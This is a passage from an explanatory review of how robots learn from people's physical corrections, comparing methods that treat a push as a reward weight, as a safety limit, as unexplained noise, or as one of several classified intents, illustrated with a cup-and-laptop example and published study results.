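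*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses pushes to correct a robot's policy. The person holds a handle on the gripper and presses against the arm while the policy keeps running, so she can feel where the policy is moving the arm and nudge it. A button on the handle marks when each correction begins and ends, and a sensor records the forces. A small second network then learns from these recordings to add an offset to the original policy's motion and to set how hard the arm presses. It learns to add no offset where nobody intervened.

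The researchers tested this on two fiddly jobs, standing up books that lay flat on a shelf and threading a belt onto two pulleys. With 50 corrected runs for each job, success rose from 40% to 100% on the books and from 20% to 70% on the belt, over 20 trials each. When people took over the arm completely instead of nudging it, the same kind of network did 45 percentage points worse on the books and 30 points worse on the belt. Retraining the original policy on all the data hardly helped, and finetuning it on the corrections alone made it worse.

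These practical gains are much bigger than any in the studies of reward learning, but the problem is different. Everybody agrees that the belt should end up on the pulleys, so a push there shows how to succeed at a known task, and the robot doesn't need to know why the person pushed. With the cup and the laptop, the difficulty is working out the reason for the push. A policy that copied the owner's pushes might well steer around the laptop in scenes that resemble the ones it has seen. But it would have no weight to compare with the length of a detour and no constraint to check a plan against, so its behavior on a desk covered in books would depend on how its network happened to generalize.

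Some researchers train policies without copying the corrections. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people's corrections determine the directions in which the robot may adjust its motion and roughly how far. The robot then practises by itself, using a reward for the task to find the best adjustment within that range. This avoids treating a hurried shove as the ideal motion, but somebody has to supply the reward, which robots in the other studies try to learn from the push.

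### A limit becomes a finite weight

Reward-learning methods represent whatever a person means by a push as a number that other numbers can outweigh. Losey and colleagues, for example, apply the same rule whether the person is correcting a tilt that would spill the coffee or a height that she merely dislikes.

The size of the weight depends on when the person stops pushing. On the desk, one push gave the laptop a weight of −3, just enough to send the arm behind it. The owner then had no reason to push again, so the weight stayed at −3. If books later block the route along the edge and stretch the one behind the laptop to 8 seconds, the straight path scores −7 against −8, and the robot carries the cup over the keyboard. The owner may have meant "never", but the robot learned only the penalty needed to change its route on a fairly clear desk. More pushes would increase the penalty, but no finite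 number of them would make it infinite. Mehta and Losey's method also caps the penalty, because its network can only give rewards between −1 and +1. Each moment above the laptop can therefore score at most 2 points below the best possible state.

Defenders of this view accept a finite weight because people's wishes differ and change, as Losey and colleagues stress, and later pushes can reduce a finite weight but not an infinite one. If the owner buys a cup with a lid and no longer minds, she can lower the weight by pushing the arm the other way.

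Another reason to treat a push as a preference is that people make mistakes. People in the second study often taught the robot things they didn't intend, and they could undo these mistakes because each one had only shifted a weight. If every push had created a prohibition, a clumsy one might have barred the robot from half the desk. A robot that only compares scores can also always find a best path among those it can physically take, whereas a robot with constraints may have no permissible plan.

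Finally, they can leave real dangers to other parts of the system. The spring-like controller keeps contact gentle whatever the weights are. Mehta and Losey suggest that designers who know a safety limit in advance, such as a maximum speed or a workspace boundary, should build it into the planner as a constraint. They concede that without such limits they can't guarantee that the robot will learn behaviour suited to people. Building in constraints works for limits a designer can foresee, but if only the laptop's owner knows a rule, and she expresses it only by pushing, the robot would still learn it as a weight.

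## The view that a push marks a limit

A robot built on this view keeps the same objective and changes only which motions are allowed. If the owner pushes the cup away from the laptop, the robot moves the boundary that the cup may not cross. Xie and colleagues present their method as the first to learn safety constraints from human feedback. Other researchers had inferred constraints from demonstrations, which require a person to show the robot a whole safe motion. Someone who can't do that may still be able to nudge the robot when it gets too close to something.

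This approach deals with the main weakness of learning weights, because the robot will not cross a limit to avoid a detour, however long. But Xie and colleagues hold the task's cost function fixed, so a push can change only the boundary. The boundary therefore moves even when the person meant just that they would prefer the robot to keep farther away.

### Only the direction counts

The robot ignores how hard or how far the person pushes. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, proposed this because people easily push too far. Suppose the owner wants the cup 2 centimetres farther from the laptop. If the robot moves the cup exactly as far as she pushes, any push longer than 4 centimetres leaves the cup farther from where she wants it than it was before. She would also have to push more carefully as the robot gets closer to the right motion.

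Jin and colleagues assume only that the push, a, points in a direction that would improve the motion:

⟨−∇J(ξ, θ*), a⟩ > 0

Here θ* is the vector of weights the person has in mind, and J is the cost under those weights (the negative of the reward). The cost falls fastest in the direction −∇J. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Half of all possible pushes therefore satisfy the condition, no matter how good the motion already is.

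In that work, the robot learned a cost function, and so a preference, from a push. Wanxin Jin, the paper's lead author, later worked on the method of Xie and colleagues, which uses almost the same inequality to learn a constraint. Both methods use the same kind of push, but the researchers let the robot change a different part of its plan in each, and they chose that part before anyone touched the robot.

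### A boundary made of features

The constraint is a weighted sum of features:

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

The robot has to learn the weights θ₁ to θᵣ. The weight of φ₀ stays at 1, because otherwise the robot could double every weight and still have the same boundary.

A planner that only had to keep g at or below zero would often run right along the boundary. Xie and colleagues therefore add a logarithmic barrier to the cost J, and the robot minimizes the total:

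B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ))

The quantity −g is the safety margin. As it shrinks towards zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and B goes to infinity, so no reduction in J can make up for reaching the boundary. γ sets how much room the robot leaves. Members of the same team proved earlier that, under mild conditions, this version of the problem has a solution that stays inside the limit and approaches the solution of the original problem as γ shrinks.

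In a simple version of the desk example, the plan is a single number d, the distance in centimetres at which the cup passes the laptop. Each extra centimetre lengthens the path and adds 1 to J, so J = d. The owner's limit is a minimum distance θ, so g = θ − d. With γ = 2, the robot minimizes d − 2 ln(d − θ), which gives d = θ + 2. The cup therefore passes 2 centimetres outside the robot's current estimate of the limit.

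### What one push rules out

The robot keeps a set of all the weights that might be right. The set starts as a box with a lower and an upper bound for each weight, and every push removes part of the set.

To decide which part, Xie and colleagues make three assumptions about people. On average, people push the robot towards safety. They push before the robot crosses their limit, since correcting a car after a crash is useless. And the smaller the safety margin, the more they care about safety compared with the task. The researchers offer these as intuitions, not as findings about how people push.

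One inequality expresses the first and third assumptions:

⟨−∇J(ξ), a⟩ + (γ / −g(ξ)) ⟨−∇g(ξ), a⟩ ≥ 0

The first term measures how much the push helps the task, and the second measures how much it helps safety. Dividing by the margin makes safety count for more when the margin is small. The second assumption is that g(ξ) < 0 for the motion the robot was planning at the time. If the robot multiplies the first inequality by the margin, both conditions are linear in the weights. Each then defines a half-space, the part of the set on one side of a flat cut. The robot discards any weights that fail either condition.

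Suppose the robot on the desk starts by assuming that the owner's minimum distance is between 0 and 20 centimetres. It guesses 10, so it plans to pass at 12. She pushes the arm away from the laptop. The first cut removes everything below 10, because if her limit were that low, the margin would already be comfortable and moving farther away wouldn't be worth the longer path. The second cut removes everything from 12 up, because she is supposed to push before the robot's plan crosses her limit. A single push has narrowed the range from 20 centimetres to 2. If she had pushed towards the laptop instead, the robot would have kept the range from 0 to 10, so a push can also relax the boundary.

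The second cut is powerful, but it is wrong if she pushes too late. Suppose her limit is 15 centimetres. The plan to pass at 12 already breaks it, yet the robot infers from her push that the limit is below 12. If she keeps pushing, its guess will rise from 11 to 11.5 and towards 12, but never past 12. The cup will pass the laptop at about 14 centimetres, which is still closer than her limit allows.

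Real plans are less rigid than this one-number example. An MPC controller looks only a short way ahead, so the owner can satisfy the assumption by pushing early, while the next stretch is still safe. If she doesn't push in time, Xie and colleagues expect her to press an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe position. The stop doesn't change the set of possible weights, although it may be the clearest sign she can give that the robot has crossed a limit.

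### How many pushes it takes

The first cut always passes through the robot's current guess. The robot's plan already minimizes B for that guess, so under those weights a small push in any direction leaves B unchanged, and the inequality holds with exactly zero on the left. If the guess is near the edge of the set, an unlucky push may remove only a small part of the set, so the robot should guess somewhere in the middle.

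The obvious middle is the centre of mass, but this takes too long to compute when there are many weights. Xie and colleagues instead find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set and take its centre, which standard optimization software can do quickly. According to their bound, each push then leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the previous volume:

Vol(Θᵢ) ≤ (1 − 1/r) Vol(Θᵢ₋₁)

Here Θᵢ is the set after push i, and r is at least 2. Suppose that the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of radius ρ. If every push meets the assumptions, no cut removes any of this ball, so the set can't become smaller than the ball. The robot must therefore find satisfactory weights within K pushes, where

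K = ln( τᵣρʳ / Vol(Θ₀) ) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

and τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

Suppose the box has sides of length 2 and the target is a ball of radius 0.1. With two weights, the box has an area of 4 and the target about 0.0314, so the ratio of target to box is 0.00785. Its logarithm is −4.85, and dividing by ln(1/2) = −0.693 gives 6.99, or 7 pushes. With four weights, the box has a volume of 16 and the target 0.00049. The logarithm of the ratio is −10.39, and dividing by ln(3/4) = −0.288 gives 36.1, or 37 pushes. With twenty weights, the same calculation gives 1,240 pushes.

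The bound is slightly too optimistic for two weights. A diagonal cut through a square leaves a triangle, and a line through the centre of that triangle can leave five ninths of its area rather than half. So the figure of 7 is a good estimate but not a strict guarantee.

In simulation, a program supplied corrections that obeyed the assumptions, and the method needed few of them. It learned a two-weight limit on how a pendulum may swing from 11.8 corrections, averaged over 50 runs. A comparison method that took the size and direction of each correction literally needed 240. A two-jointed arm learned a five-weight boundary around a narrow corridor from 25 to 30 corrections.

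### Tests with people

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 people at Arizona State University, 13 of them men, for two computer games and an experiment with a real robot arm. In the first game, a drone had to fly through a narrow gate. In the second, a robot arm had to pass its gripper through a slot. Neither robot had the exact position of its opening. Participants corrected the robots with keys such as "left" or "up", so the games tested the learning method but not physical pushing. A trial failed if the participant gave up or needed more than 25 corrections.

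In the real experiment, a robot arm had to pour water into a sink while carrying a watering pot past it. The robot didn't know the sink's exact size or position. When a participant took hold of any part of the arm, the motors stopped resisting, and the robot used the gripper's resulting displacement as the correction. The pot's nozzle stayed sealed until the participant was satisfied with the motion. The researchers then opened it and counted the trial as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink.

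| Task | Trials per person | Successful trials | Corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone through a gate (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Passing a gripper through a slot (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water on the move (real arm) | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are good results for people who had never used the system. The drone's constraint had 20 weights, so 16 corrections is very few compared with the worst case. However, participants could stop as soon as the drone flew well, and by then it had learned only the top edge of the gate. All its targets were above the gate, so it approached high and people mostly corrected it there. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if given a target below the gate. On the desk, an owner who only pushes the cup away from the laptop's left side might leave the right side unprotected.

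The pouring study also doesn't show that the participants had a limit in mind. The researchers told them what the robot was supposed to achieve, and measured success by how much water reached the sink, without separately measuring how much the robot spilled. In one trial, the robot could already pour into the sink after three corrections, but the participant kept correcting it because of the pot's height and angle. That sounds at least partly like a preference. The robot learned this preference as part of a safety constraint because it had no other way to represent it, and still completed the task. The study also didn't include a robot that learned weights from the same pushes, so it can't show that treating the pushes as limits worked better.

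### When the push meant something else

A robot can learn a false limit without any sign that something is wrong. Suppose the owner has no minimum distance in mind and would just like a little more room between the cup and her laptop. From her push, the robot infers a minimum of between 10 and 12 centimetres and guesses 11. The cup now passes at 13 centimetres, so she is content and stops pushing. On a clear desk, nobody could tell this robot from one that had learned a preference. Then a pile of books blocks every route except one that passes 8 centimetres from the laptop. She would gladly accept that route, but it breaks the robot's 11-centimetre limit, so the robot stays where it is.

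She can't fully undo the mistake either. If she pushes the arm towards the laptop on a clear day, the guess drops to 10.5, then 10.25, and so on towards 10. It can't go lower because her first push permanently ruled out everything below 10. The same would happen if she had pushed only because her hand was in the way.

Xie and colleagues give the robot a way to detect when its hypotheses don't fit. They prove that if the right weights lie outside the starting box, and every push is consistent with them, the remaining set shrinks towards the edge of the box. When the robot has used nearly all the pushes the bound allows, it checks whether its guess is very close to an edge. If so, it reports misspecification instead of a learned constraint. In a simulated test with a box too small to contain the pendulum's true weights, the guesses drifted steadily to the edge and the robot stopped after seven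 corrections.

This check would detect some people who have only preferences. For example, an owner might not mind the cup near her laptop and might push the arm back every time it makes a needless detour. The robot's guess would fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and approach zero, the edge of its range. The robot would then have good reason to report that none of its limits describes what she wants.

The robot wouldn't detect that a person's pushes contradict each other, because contradictory pushes never rule out every hypothesis. Each push removes the hypotheses on one side of a cut through the current guess, and since that guess lies inside the set, some hypotheses always remain on the other side. If the owner pushes the arm away on Monday because there is plenty of room and back on Tuesday because she is in a hurry, the range of possible minimum distances narrows both times. After a few weeks,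 the robot will have settled on a precise minimum distance that she never had in mind.

The check can also miss a single bad push among many good ones. In the book example, the guess gets stuck at 10 centimetres, in the middle of the original range. The proof about misspecification implies that this happens with more weights too. If one push removes the right weights and all the others are consistent with them, the guesses end up on the cut made by the bad push, which can run through the middle of the box. The robot would then report success, although the person might have noticed much earlier that it wasn't responding properly. Wrong corrections were the main reason for failure in the user studies. In one failed drone trial, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and couldn't correct the drone afterwards.

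Averaging several pushes before each cut helps a little, and Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the cuts or screening out suspicious pushes. Later work from the same group addresses the problem directly, but for rewards rather than limits. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask people which of two motions they prefer, and prove that with strict cuts one false answer permanently removes the true reward. They instead collect answers in batches, typically of ten, and count how many answers fit each hypothesis. If the designer allows for two false answers in a batch of ten, any hypothesis that fits at least eight survives. The true reward therefore survives as long as the designer hasn't underestimated the number of false answers. In a simulated walking task with 30% of the answers reversed, this method scored 417, compared with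 277 for a standard reward-learning method. With no false answers, the scores were 459 and 444, respectively.

A robot could presumably treat pushes the same way, so that an occasional push by someone whose hand was in the way would do no lasting harm. But it would have to collect a batch of pushes before moving its boundary, and people in the pouring study needed only about seven in total. Voting also wouldn't help if the owner had only a preference, because every push would then mislead the robot, possibly in the same way.

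### Learning only from being stopped

Other researchers also treat a correction as a mark of unacceptable behaviour but ignore its direction. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) cites Spencer and colleagues (2020) for the idea that whether a person steps in directly shows which behaviour is unacceptable. Spencer and colleagues also warned that a robot that only copies what people do after stepping in may learn to correct its mistakes rather than avoid them.

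*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a simple reward. The robot gets −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, and learns by trial and error to maximize the total. The penalty is finite, but the robot has no other reward that could outweigh it, so it tries to avoid interventions whatever else that involves. Luo and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but one that avoided interventions would learn to stay out of that situation.

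The method needs people to intervene at informative moments, but their corrections don't have to be good. In a simulated task in which a robot hand turned a pen, it scored 78 on average when a program intervened because the robot's action was clearly worse than the program's own, and 35 when the program intervened at random. With a human supervisor, a real arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

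Pronovost and colleagues show why this can go badly wrong. They describe each way of behaving by how often it leads the robot to take each action a in each situation s, and call this frequency d(s, a). If φ(s, a) is the probability that the person intervenes there, the rate of interventions is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The achievable values of d form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because I(d) is linear, the behaviours with the fewest interventions make up a face of that solid, which may be a single corner. If the person steps in whenever the robot departs from the best behaviour, the face is a corner, and the robot can learn the task just by avoiding interventions. If she steps in only when it does one particular bad thing, the face is large and includes many ways of failing at the task without ever being stopped.

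The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander. A program stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground, and a lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground altogether. A robot arm that learned only to avoid pushes could likewise leave the cup where it was. Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, adds a penalty for straying from the robot's initial behaviour, on the assumption that this behaviour already contains something useful about the task. In one set of lander tests, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. The robot of Xie and colleagues avoids this problem because it has the task's objective from the start and looks for the motion that best meets it within the boundary.

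RIFT also worked well when some stops were unjustified. When the program added false stops at a rate that would interrupt four out of five successful landings, RIFT succeeded 92% of the time and RLIF 47%. However, the experiments involved no human supervisors, and the false stops came at random moments. A person's pushes are less random. For example, if the owner usually rests her hand at the same spot beside the laptop, her pushes will keep marking that spot as bad, and the robot may learn to avoid it even when she is out of the room.

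## The view that unexplained pushes should teach the robot less

Suppose the owner pushes the arm away from her laptop, but the designer never gave the robot a feature for laptops. A robot that learns weights will still explain the push with the features it has. If the push also lowered the cup, the robot may conclude that she likes cups carried close to the desk. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake. A person pushes an arm away from her body, and the robot, which has no feature for distance from people, learns to move closer to the table.

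Keeping a probability for every set of weights doesn't prevent this, because the robot still assumes that one of the sets is right. When none of them is, the robot's model is misspecified. Xie and colleagues' robot can detect this only after many pushes, when it has nearly run out of hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues want the robot to check for it at every push, before learning from it. If nothing the robot can represent explains the push well, the person probably "meant to correct something else (or possibly nothing at all)", and the robot should barely change its weights.

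### Measuring wasted effort

The method starts from the same model of people as the basic reward update, which treats everyone as equally consistent all the time. Bobu and colleagues replace that assumption with an unknown number β:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp( β [ θ·Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖u‖² ] )

Here u is the push, ξₕ is the bent path it leads to, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. If β is large, the person nearly always picks the best push for her purpose. If β is zero, all pushes are equally likely whatever her purpose, which is the assumption behind robots that absorb a push without learning from it. A robot that estimates β can therefore learn from some pushes and not others. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) calls β the robot's situational confidence.

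Estimating β and θ together takes too long while the arm is moving. The researchers therefore assume that the person first decides how the features should change, and then looks for an easy way to change them. The robot computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the push's probability is then

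(k/2) ln β − βλ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² )

where k is the number of components in the push. Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives the estimate:

β̂ = k / ( 2λ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

The bracket is the wasted effort. The more the person wasted, the lower the robot's confidence that it understands what she was doing.

This example compares two pushes at the desk, again with invented numbers. One of the robot's features measures how many seconds the cup spends above the laptop, which depends on the cup's sideways position but not its height. In the first push, the owner moves the cup off the laptop with 5 newtons sideways and 1 newton upwards. In the second, her hand is under the arm, so she lifts it with 12 newtons and also happens to push it sideways with 5. Both pushes cut the time above the laptop by 0.6 seconds, and 5 newtons sideways would have been enough to do that. For simplicity, the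 table treats each push as a force with three components and sets λ to 0.1. The real system uses the torques at the joints.

| | Moving the cup off the laptop | Lifting the arm off a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Squared effort | 5² + 1² = 26 | 5² + 12² = 169 |
| Least squared effort | 25 | 25 |
| Wasted effort | 1 | 144 |
| Confidence β̂ | 15 | 0.10 |

The formula uses the absolute amount of wasted effort, so pushing harder in exactly the same direction lowers the confidence. If the owner gives the first push twice as hard, the waste rises from 1 to 4 and the confidence falls from 15 to 3.75. This is awkward for limits, because someone who sees coffee about to spill on her laptop may well shove harder than someone with a mild preference, and the formula would assign her push a lower confidence.

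### From low confidence to a small update

The robot also needs to know which values of β̂ are low. The researchers recorded pushes from people whose aims they knew, and fitted one distribution to the values for pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to the rest. From these the robot calculates p, the probability that its features explain a new push, and scales the usual update by it:

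θ̂_new = θ̂_old + α p ΔΦ

In full, p = A / (A + B), where

A = P(explained | β̂) exp( θ̂_new·ΔΦ )
B = P(unexplained | β̂) (ν/π)^(k/2) exp( −ν‖ΔΦ‖² )

B treats the feature change as random scatter around the robot's planned path, and ν sets how narrow that scatter is. Because the new weights appear on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically. When p is 1, the rule reduces to the basic update, and when p is 0, the weights don't change.

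In the earlier example, a full update moved the laptop weight from 0 to −3. Suppose p is 0.9 for the push off the laptop and 0.1 for the push off the hand. The push off the laptop moves the weight from 0 to −2.7. The straight path then scores −6.7 against −6 for the path behind the laptop, so the arm takes the path behind. The push off the hand moves the weight from 0 to only −0.3. The straight path then scores −4.3, and the arm correctly keeps to its old route.

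Bobu and colleagues also suggest two simpler responses to a push that no hypothesis explains. If the person and the robot are doing a job together, such as moving an object, the robot can stop and ask what she meant. If the robot is working alone near her, it can discard the push and carry on.

### What happened with real pushes

The researchers tested whether β̂ separates the two kinds of push by asking 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its angle, and pushed only once per run. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been with different subsets of the robot's features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

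Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, because some people pushed much more efficiently than others. This is good evidence of a difference on average, but it doesn't establish how often a robot would judge a single push correctly. The recordings also confirmed the problem, since even unexplained pushes noticeably changed the robot's known features, and a robot without the check would have learned from those changes.

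The user study had 12 participants, 10 of them with technical backgrounds. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each mistake, it had the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks. Participants saw the wrong path and the right one, then corrected a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. When the robot lacked the feature, they were also told to correct any unwanted changes it made.

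| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the correct path's features | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller when the robot estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising because in half the tasks neither robot could represent what they wanted. The method stopped the robot from learning something false about the cup's height, but could not teach it to keep the cup upright.

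### One low score for two very different pushes

Nobody in these experiments pushed the arm because their hand was in the way, so any claim about momentary reactions is an extrapolation. The formula suggests that many of them would score low, since a person clearing her hand has no reason to change the robot's features efficiently. But a limit on something the robot has no feature for may score just as low. If the robot discards every push it can't explain, the consequences differ:

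| What the person meant | Can the robot's features express it? | Likely confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Yes | High | The robot learns a finite weight |
| Limit | No | Low | It carries the next cup over the laptop |
| Preference | Yes | High | It learns a weight |
| Preference | No | Low | The owner has to keep pushing |
| Momentary reaction | No | Low | It returns to its old path, as it should |

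Treating the push as noise is dangerous in the second row, though harmless in the last. A robot that stops and asks would avoid the danger, but it would also ask about hands. High confidence doesn't distinguish a limit from a preference, because β̂ measures how well the push fits a feature, and the robot still stores whatever it learns as a weight.

Some momentary reactions will also score high. If the owner is typing and pushes the arm sideways off her hands, her push also efficiently reduces the arm's time above the laptop, so the robot will confidently learn that she wants the laptop avoided. Bobu and colleagues saw this kind of mistake when people demonstrated whole motions. They asked 12 people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the demonstrations also stayed clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred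 with high confidence that the person cared about avoiding the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it used all 12 demonstrations, because the others had not avoided it.

They call this the method's biggest limitation and expect it to get worse as robots get more features. In the hand example, a robot that also had a feature for the cup's height and considered both features together would find no wasted effort, since no smaller push could have changed both by the same amounts. In practice, the researchers calculate β̂ separately for each feature, because people often change two by accident. The hand push would still score 0.10 as a correction about the laptop, but 0.60 as one about height. If the set of hypotheses is very flexible, at least one will explain almost any single push, and only many varied pushes can show that no single hypothesis explains them all.

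Low confidence may also mean that the robot's model of the person is wrong, rather than its hypotheses. When people demonstrated keeping a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table at once, so their natural motion looked like noise even though the robot had the right feature. The method also needs recordings of people with known aims before it can interpret β̂, and those recordings may not suit another robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put shapes into holes. Corrections that took more effort were generally more precise, but among robots that usually failed, this link was weaker for one that exaggerated its movements to signal its goal than for one that took direct paths. People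 also tended to withhold necessary corrections from a robot that usually failed and to give unnecessary ones to a robot that usually succeeded.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the single β with one for each feature. Their robot learns from demonstrations, and the researchers point out that people who carry a cup past a laptop at many different distances may not care about the distance or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

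### Teaching the robot what it is missing

A robot that learns less from a push it can't explain still lacks the feature that would explain it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot respond to low confidence by asking the person for feature traces, which are short guided motions from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, the person puts the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

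A neural network learns to give each position a value that falls along every trace. It compares positions in pairs, much as Mehta and Losey's network compares motions, and is trained to give the earlier position in each pair the higher value. Training also moves the values at the start of all the traces towards the same high value and those at the end towards the same low one. Every pair of positions on a trace is a training example, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, supplies 741 examples. The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push, which it can now explain, to update the weight.

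The researchers compared this with learning a reward directly from demonstrations. In three tasks with a real arm, each with one feature missing, an expert provided up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator, and their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. But the researchers had told them which features to teach. The method assumes that someone who has just pushed a robot can work out on their own which feature it is missing.

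If the push expressed a limit, this is clearly better than discarding it, because the robot at least gains a way to represent the laptop. But the robot still represents her wish as a weight on a graded feature, and the researchers say that people might find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features "like constraints" with traces. The method also handles momentary reactions poorly. The algorithm asks for traces after any push with low enough confidence, so an owner who only wanted to free her hand might have to give the robot ten traces when she had nothing to teach it.

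*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the approach to robots that start with no features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses speech instead of traces. A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover a spoken correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and writes a new feature if they don't.

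### Learning more from clumsy pushes

Shrinking the update can also go too far. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, point out that a robot that learns only from efficient pushes may learn nothing from a very clumsy person, even if it has every feature it needs. Their robot keeps learning but changes the direction and size of its updates:

θ̂_new = θ̂_old + α( g + ĝ )

Here g is the ordinary update and ĝ is a correction that a neural network supplies. The network trains beforehand on simulated people who push imperfectly, and it tries to make every update bring the weights closer to the true ones, θ*:

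‖θ* − θ̂_new‖² < ‖θ* − θ̂_old‖²

If the laptop weight is 0 and should be −1, for example, any negative step smaller than 2 brings it closer to −1. A larger one overshoots so far that the weight ends up further from −1 than before.

To train the network, the designer also has to supply a prior, a guess about what people are likely to want. In one example, people either want the cup kept away from a laptop or don't care. Under the ordinary rule, the robot could learn opposite things from two similar pushes. Once the network was trained, the robot learned to avoid the laptop from any push in one range and to ignore it from any push in another.

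In simulated tests with an arm, StROL lost less reward than the β method and the one-feature-at-a-time rule when people's preferences fitted the prior, even if the people were noisier than in training. When the prior was wrong, StROL did about as well as the others. Twelve people then taught a real arm three ways to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. The prior did not include one of the three ways. Averaged over the three tasks, StROL learned more accurately and needed less correction time than either other method.

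However, the simulations gave every method all the relevant features, so they tested how the methods handle clumsy pushes, not the missing features that the β method was built to detect. The β method assumes that an odd push may have had nothing to do with the robot's features, while StROL treats it as a poor attempt to express one of the wishes in its prior. If the owner knocks the arm aside to free her hand, StROL may therefore draw a firm conclusion about the laptop from a vague sideways push. Mehta and colleagues limit StROL's correction to the size of the ordinary update, which leaves people some room to teach wishes the designer didn't expect. But the prior contains only lasting wishes, so it doesn't account for a person who only wanted the arm to move for a moment.

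## The view that the robot should first classify the push

A robot built on this view works out what kind of push it has received before it changes anything. It can then treat one push as a command to stop and the next as a request for a small change of route, whereas Losey and colleagues' method always adjusts weights and Xie and colleagues' method always moves a boundary.

Song and colleagues' earlier planner responded to every push by replanning the path. In their *TATIC*, published in March 2026, the robot first sorts brief pushes into five classes: guide, yield, slow, stop and switch. They developed it for taking desktop computers apart, with the robot handing over tools and putting parts away while a person loosens fasteners and releases latches.

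### From a push to a response

The robot first estimates the force and location of the push from its joint torques. It repeats the estimate over short time windows because the force can change during a push.

It then describes the push relative to its own direction of travel. In fixed room coordinates, a push away from the laptop might point north today and south after somebody turns the desk round, although its meaning hasn't changed. If v is the planned velocity and z points straight up, the robot's axes are

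e₁ = v / ‖v‖ (forward)
e₂ = (z × e₁) / ‖z × e₁‖ (sideways)
e₃ = e₁ × e₂ (upward, if the arm is moving horizontally)

When the arm has almost stopped, v no longer gives a reliable direction, so the robot keeps the last forward axis it had.

The features include the direction and size of the force, the planned speed and the part of the arm that the person touched. Others describe the job. The designers mark out a hemisphere around the work area, and one feature measures how far inside its boundary the contact is:

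d = R − ‖p − O‖

Here p is the point of contact, O is the centre of the hemisphere and R is its radius. The robot also calculates how closely the push aligns with the direction out of the hemisphere and with the direction towards each of two possible next targets. A final feature records whether the planner's choice of next target is uncertain.

A temporal convolutional network classifies the push from these features. It takes in a short stretch of recent data and combines each moment only with earlier ones, so it can run while the person is still pushing. It outputs a probability for each class and the numbers the robot needs to respond, such as how far to bend the path or how much to slow down. The network learns each number only from pushes of the relevant class, so it learns how much to slow down only from "slow" pushes.

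The robot acts on the most probable class. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because Song and colleagues don't sort pushes into limits, preferences and momentary reactions.

| Class | What the robot does | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Bends the next stretch of path and keeps the same endpoint | Momentary reaction, or a preference that it will forget |
| Yield | Enlarges the hemisphere and plans around it as an obstacle | Limit |
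| Slow | Keeps its path but moves more slowly | Momentary reaction, or a preference that it will forget |
| Stop | Holds still until the person taps it repeatedly | Momentary reaction to a hazard |
| Switch | Goes to the other possible target | A new goal for this job |

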